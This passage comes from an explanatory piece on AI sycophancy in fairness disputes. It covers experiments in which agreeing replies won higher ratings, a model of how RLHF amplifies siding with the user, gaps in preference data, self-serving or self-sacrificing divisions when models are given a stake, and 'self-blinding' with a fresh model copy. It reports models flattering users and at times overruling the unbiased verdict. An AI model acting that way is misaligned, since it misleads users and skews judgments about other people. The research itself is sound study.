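Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters they wrote after a disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. In the second experiment, the effect was about the same whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

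No group talked to a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the disagreeing model making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so people who felt more in the right weren't necessarily mistaken. Even so, an AI that chats agreeably with Hana before asking for her figure may get a more biased figure than it otherwise would. She may not notice the influence, since participants often described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair".

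### How training on approval could produce sycophancy

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that take their side, the reward model will learn to score such answers higher, and the language model will learn to give them more often.

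This bias should be strongest when people rate the answers to their own questions. If a night worker asks a chatbot whether her shift deserves more and then rates its reply, she is judging her own case, but the developer may treat her rating as a measure of quality.

There is good evidence that people prefer answers that take their side. In the experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The pattern is weaker in existing training data. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three public datasets. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

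*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses what happens next. In its standard model of training,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × *M*(agreeing answers) / *M*(other answers)

where *M* is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over answers of that kind, *r* is the reward model's score, and *β* is how strongly the training pursues high scores.

Suppose a model sides with the user half the time before training, and agreeing answers always score one unit higher than others. With *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, so the model ends up siding with the user 73% of the time. With *β* = 2, it does so 88% of the time. A model with a firm view that initially sided with the user only 1% of the time would still do so less than 3% of the time with *β* = 1. Training of this kind probably shifts answers about fairness more than answers about arithmetic, because a model is less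 likely to start with a firm view about fairness.

The paper's experiments support this part of the explanation. Reward models often scored agreement higher, and these differences changed behaviour in every set-up tested. The formula applies to any behaviour, but because the paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, its experiments provide less direct evidence about siding with the user in a dispute.

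None of these studies traced bias in judgments of fairness all the way from the people rating answers to the model trained on their ratings. A study could do this by training one model on ratings from people involved in disputes and another on spectators' ratings of the same answers, then comparing how often each model tells both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault.

Training can also reduce the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B to favour particular values, and the version that favoured responsibility sided with both parties in 23% of pairs. This version could answer only yes or no, so the comparison with the original 68% is rough.

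*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes another remedy, which is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from making sycophancy more common. This is easier to apply to false beliefs than to judgments of fairness. A developer can list false claims about geography, but listing false claims about what night workers deserve would require the judgments the AI is supposed to learn.

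### What preference data leave out

To correct the ratings, a developer would first need to know which raters had a stake. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and a label showing which answer the rater preferred. They often include a time and sometimes an identifier for the rater. None of these fields records whether the rater was a party to the dispute or would gain from the answer.

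Suppose raters in a dataset preferred the answer supporting the user 60% of the time. Perhaps all raters did so at that rate because the users were usually right. Or perhaps half of the ratings came from users judging their own disputes, who preferred the supportive answer 80% of the time, and half from spectators, who preferred it 40% of the time. The recorded labels would be the same in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from them how much the raters' stakes contributed.

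Someone who writes "my shift deserves more" in a prompt probably has a stake, but the dataset may not record whether that person or a hired rater chose between the answers. If raters have no identifiers, researchers also can't compare the same person's ratings with and without a stake.

Developers could fix part of this by recording whether each rater wrote the prompt or was involved in the dispute. But they would still miss people like the distant night nurse, whose only stake is in the principle.

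### When the model has a stake

A model can also judge a division in which it is supposedly one of the recipients. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using problems from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 experiment. Each problem asked for the fairest way to share several items, sometimes with money, among people who valued them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

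One of the paper's examples shows why a stake could matter. Nils values three items at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Oda values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | Nils receives | Oda receives | Value to Nils | Value to Oda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for both | Third item | First item | 35 | 35 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | First item | Second and third items | 45 | 65 |
| Largest total | First and third items | Second item | 80 | 40 |

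The model would gain most by favouring the largest total if a prompt gave it the role of Nils, and by favouring the worse-off person if the prompt gave it the role of Oda.

All four models changed their divisions when the prompt made them a recipient, with some changes self-serving and others self-sacrificing. People showed no significant change on the same problems, but many of the experiments that assigned people roles did find a bias, so this doesn't show that models are more biased in general. The models were from 2024, and their stake existed only in the prompt. They may have imitated how people in that position write, which can be greedy or polite.

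The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely proposed the most equal division themselves but consistently chose it from a list. An AI dividing a bonus among workers could therefore give different answers depending on how it is asked, even if nothing about the workers has changed and it has no stake of its own.

### Letting a blinded copy decide

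Christian and Mazor also tested a way to remove the user's influence, which they call *self-blinding*. The model sends the dispute to a fresh copy of itself, with "my side" and "their side" replaced by labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The copy receives both accounts but isn't told which person is the user. It returns a verdict, and the original model then gives its answer.

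Research on hindsight shows that once people know something, they are bad at working out what they would have thought without it, even when told to try. Mara could ask someone who doesn't know which shift she works, but that person would have different experiences and opinions. A fresh copy of a model, by contrast, has had exactly the same training and differs only in its prompt. Researchers can therefore measure the bias in a single verdict, whereas Messick and Sentis could only compare the averages of two groups.

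Simply instructing a model to ignore the information worked much less well. GPT-4.1 shifted towards the user by an average of 9.34 without any instruction, and by between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions. When told not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user by 5.94. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 whatever the instruction.

In a related test, the models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender moved its answers further from those it gave when it really didn't know. The average distance was 9.24 on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.85 without that instruction.

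Self-blinding brought the verdicts on disputes much closer to those of a model that didn't know who the user was, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy's verdict in 79% of cases, and did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen showed a similar difference. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. That may be too strong, because a model that averaged its own biased leaning with the copy's verdict would produce the same pattern without intending to favour anyone. One solution they suggest is to let the blinded copy take over the conversation, so that the informed model can't overrule it.

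Models are not yet good at blinding themselves. In the disputes, they rarely consulted a copy without prompting and often gave it too little information when they did. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the blinded prompts for the main test themselves. In the test on race and gender, GPT-4.1 usually removed direct mentions of both but left gendered pronouns in up to a third of its messages to the copy.

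A perfectly blinded copy would stop favouring the person who asks, but it would still undervalue night work if its training had taught it to. In the factory, it would also need an account from each shift, because hiding Hana's name would not supply the facts she left out.
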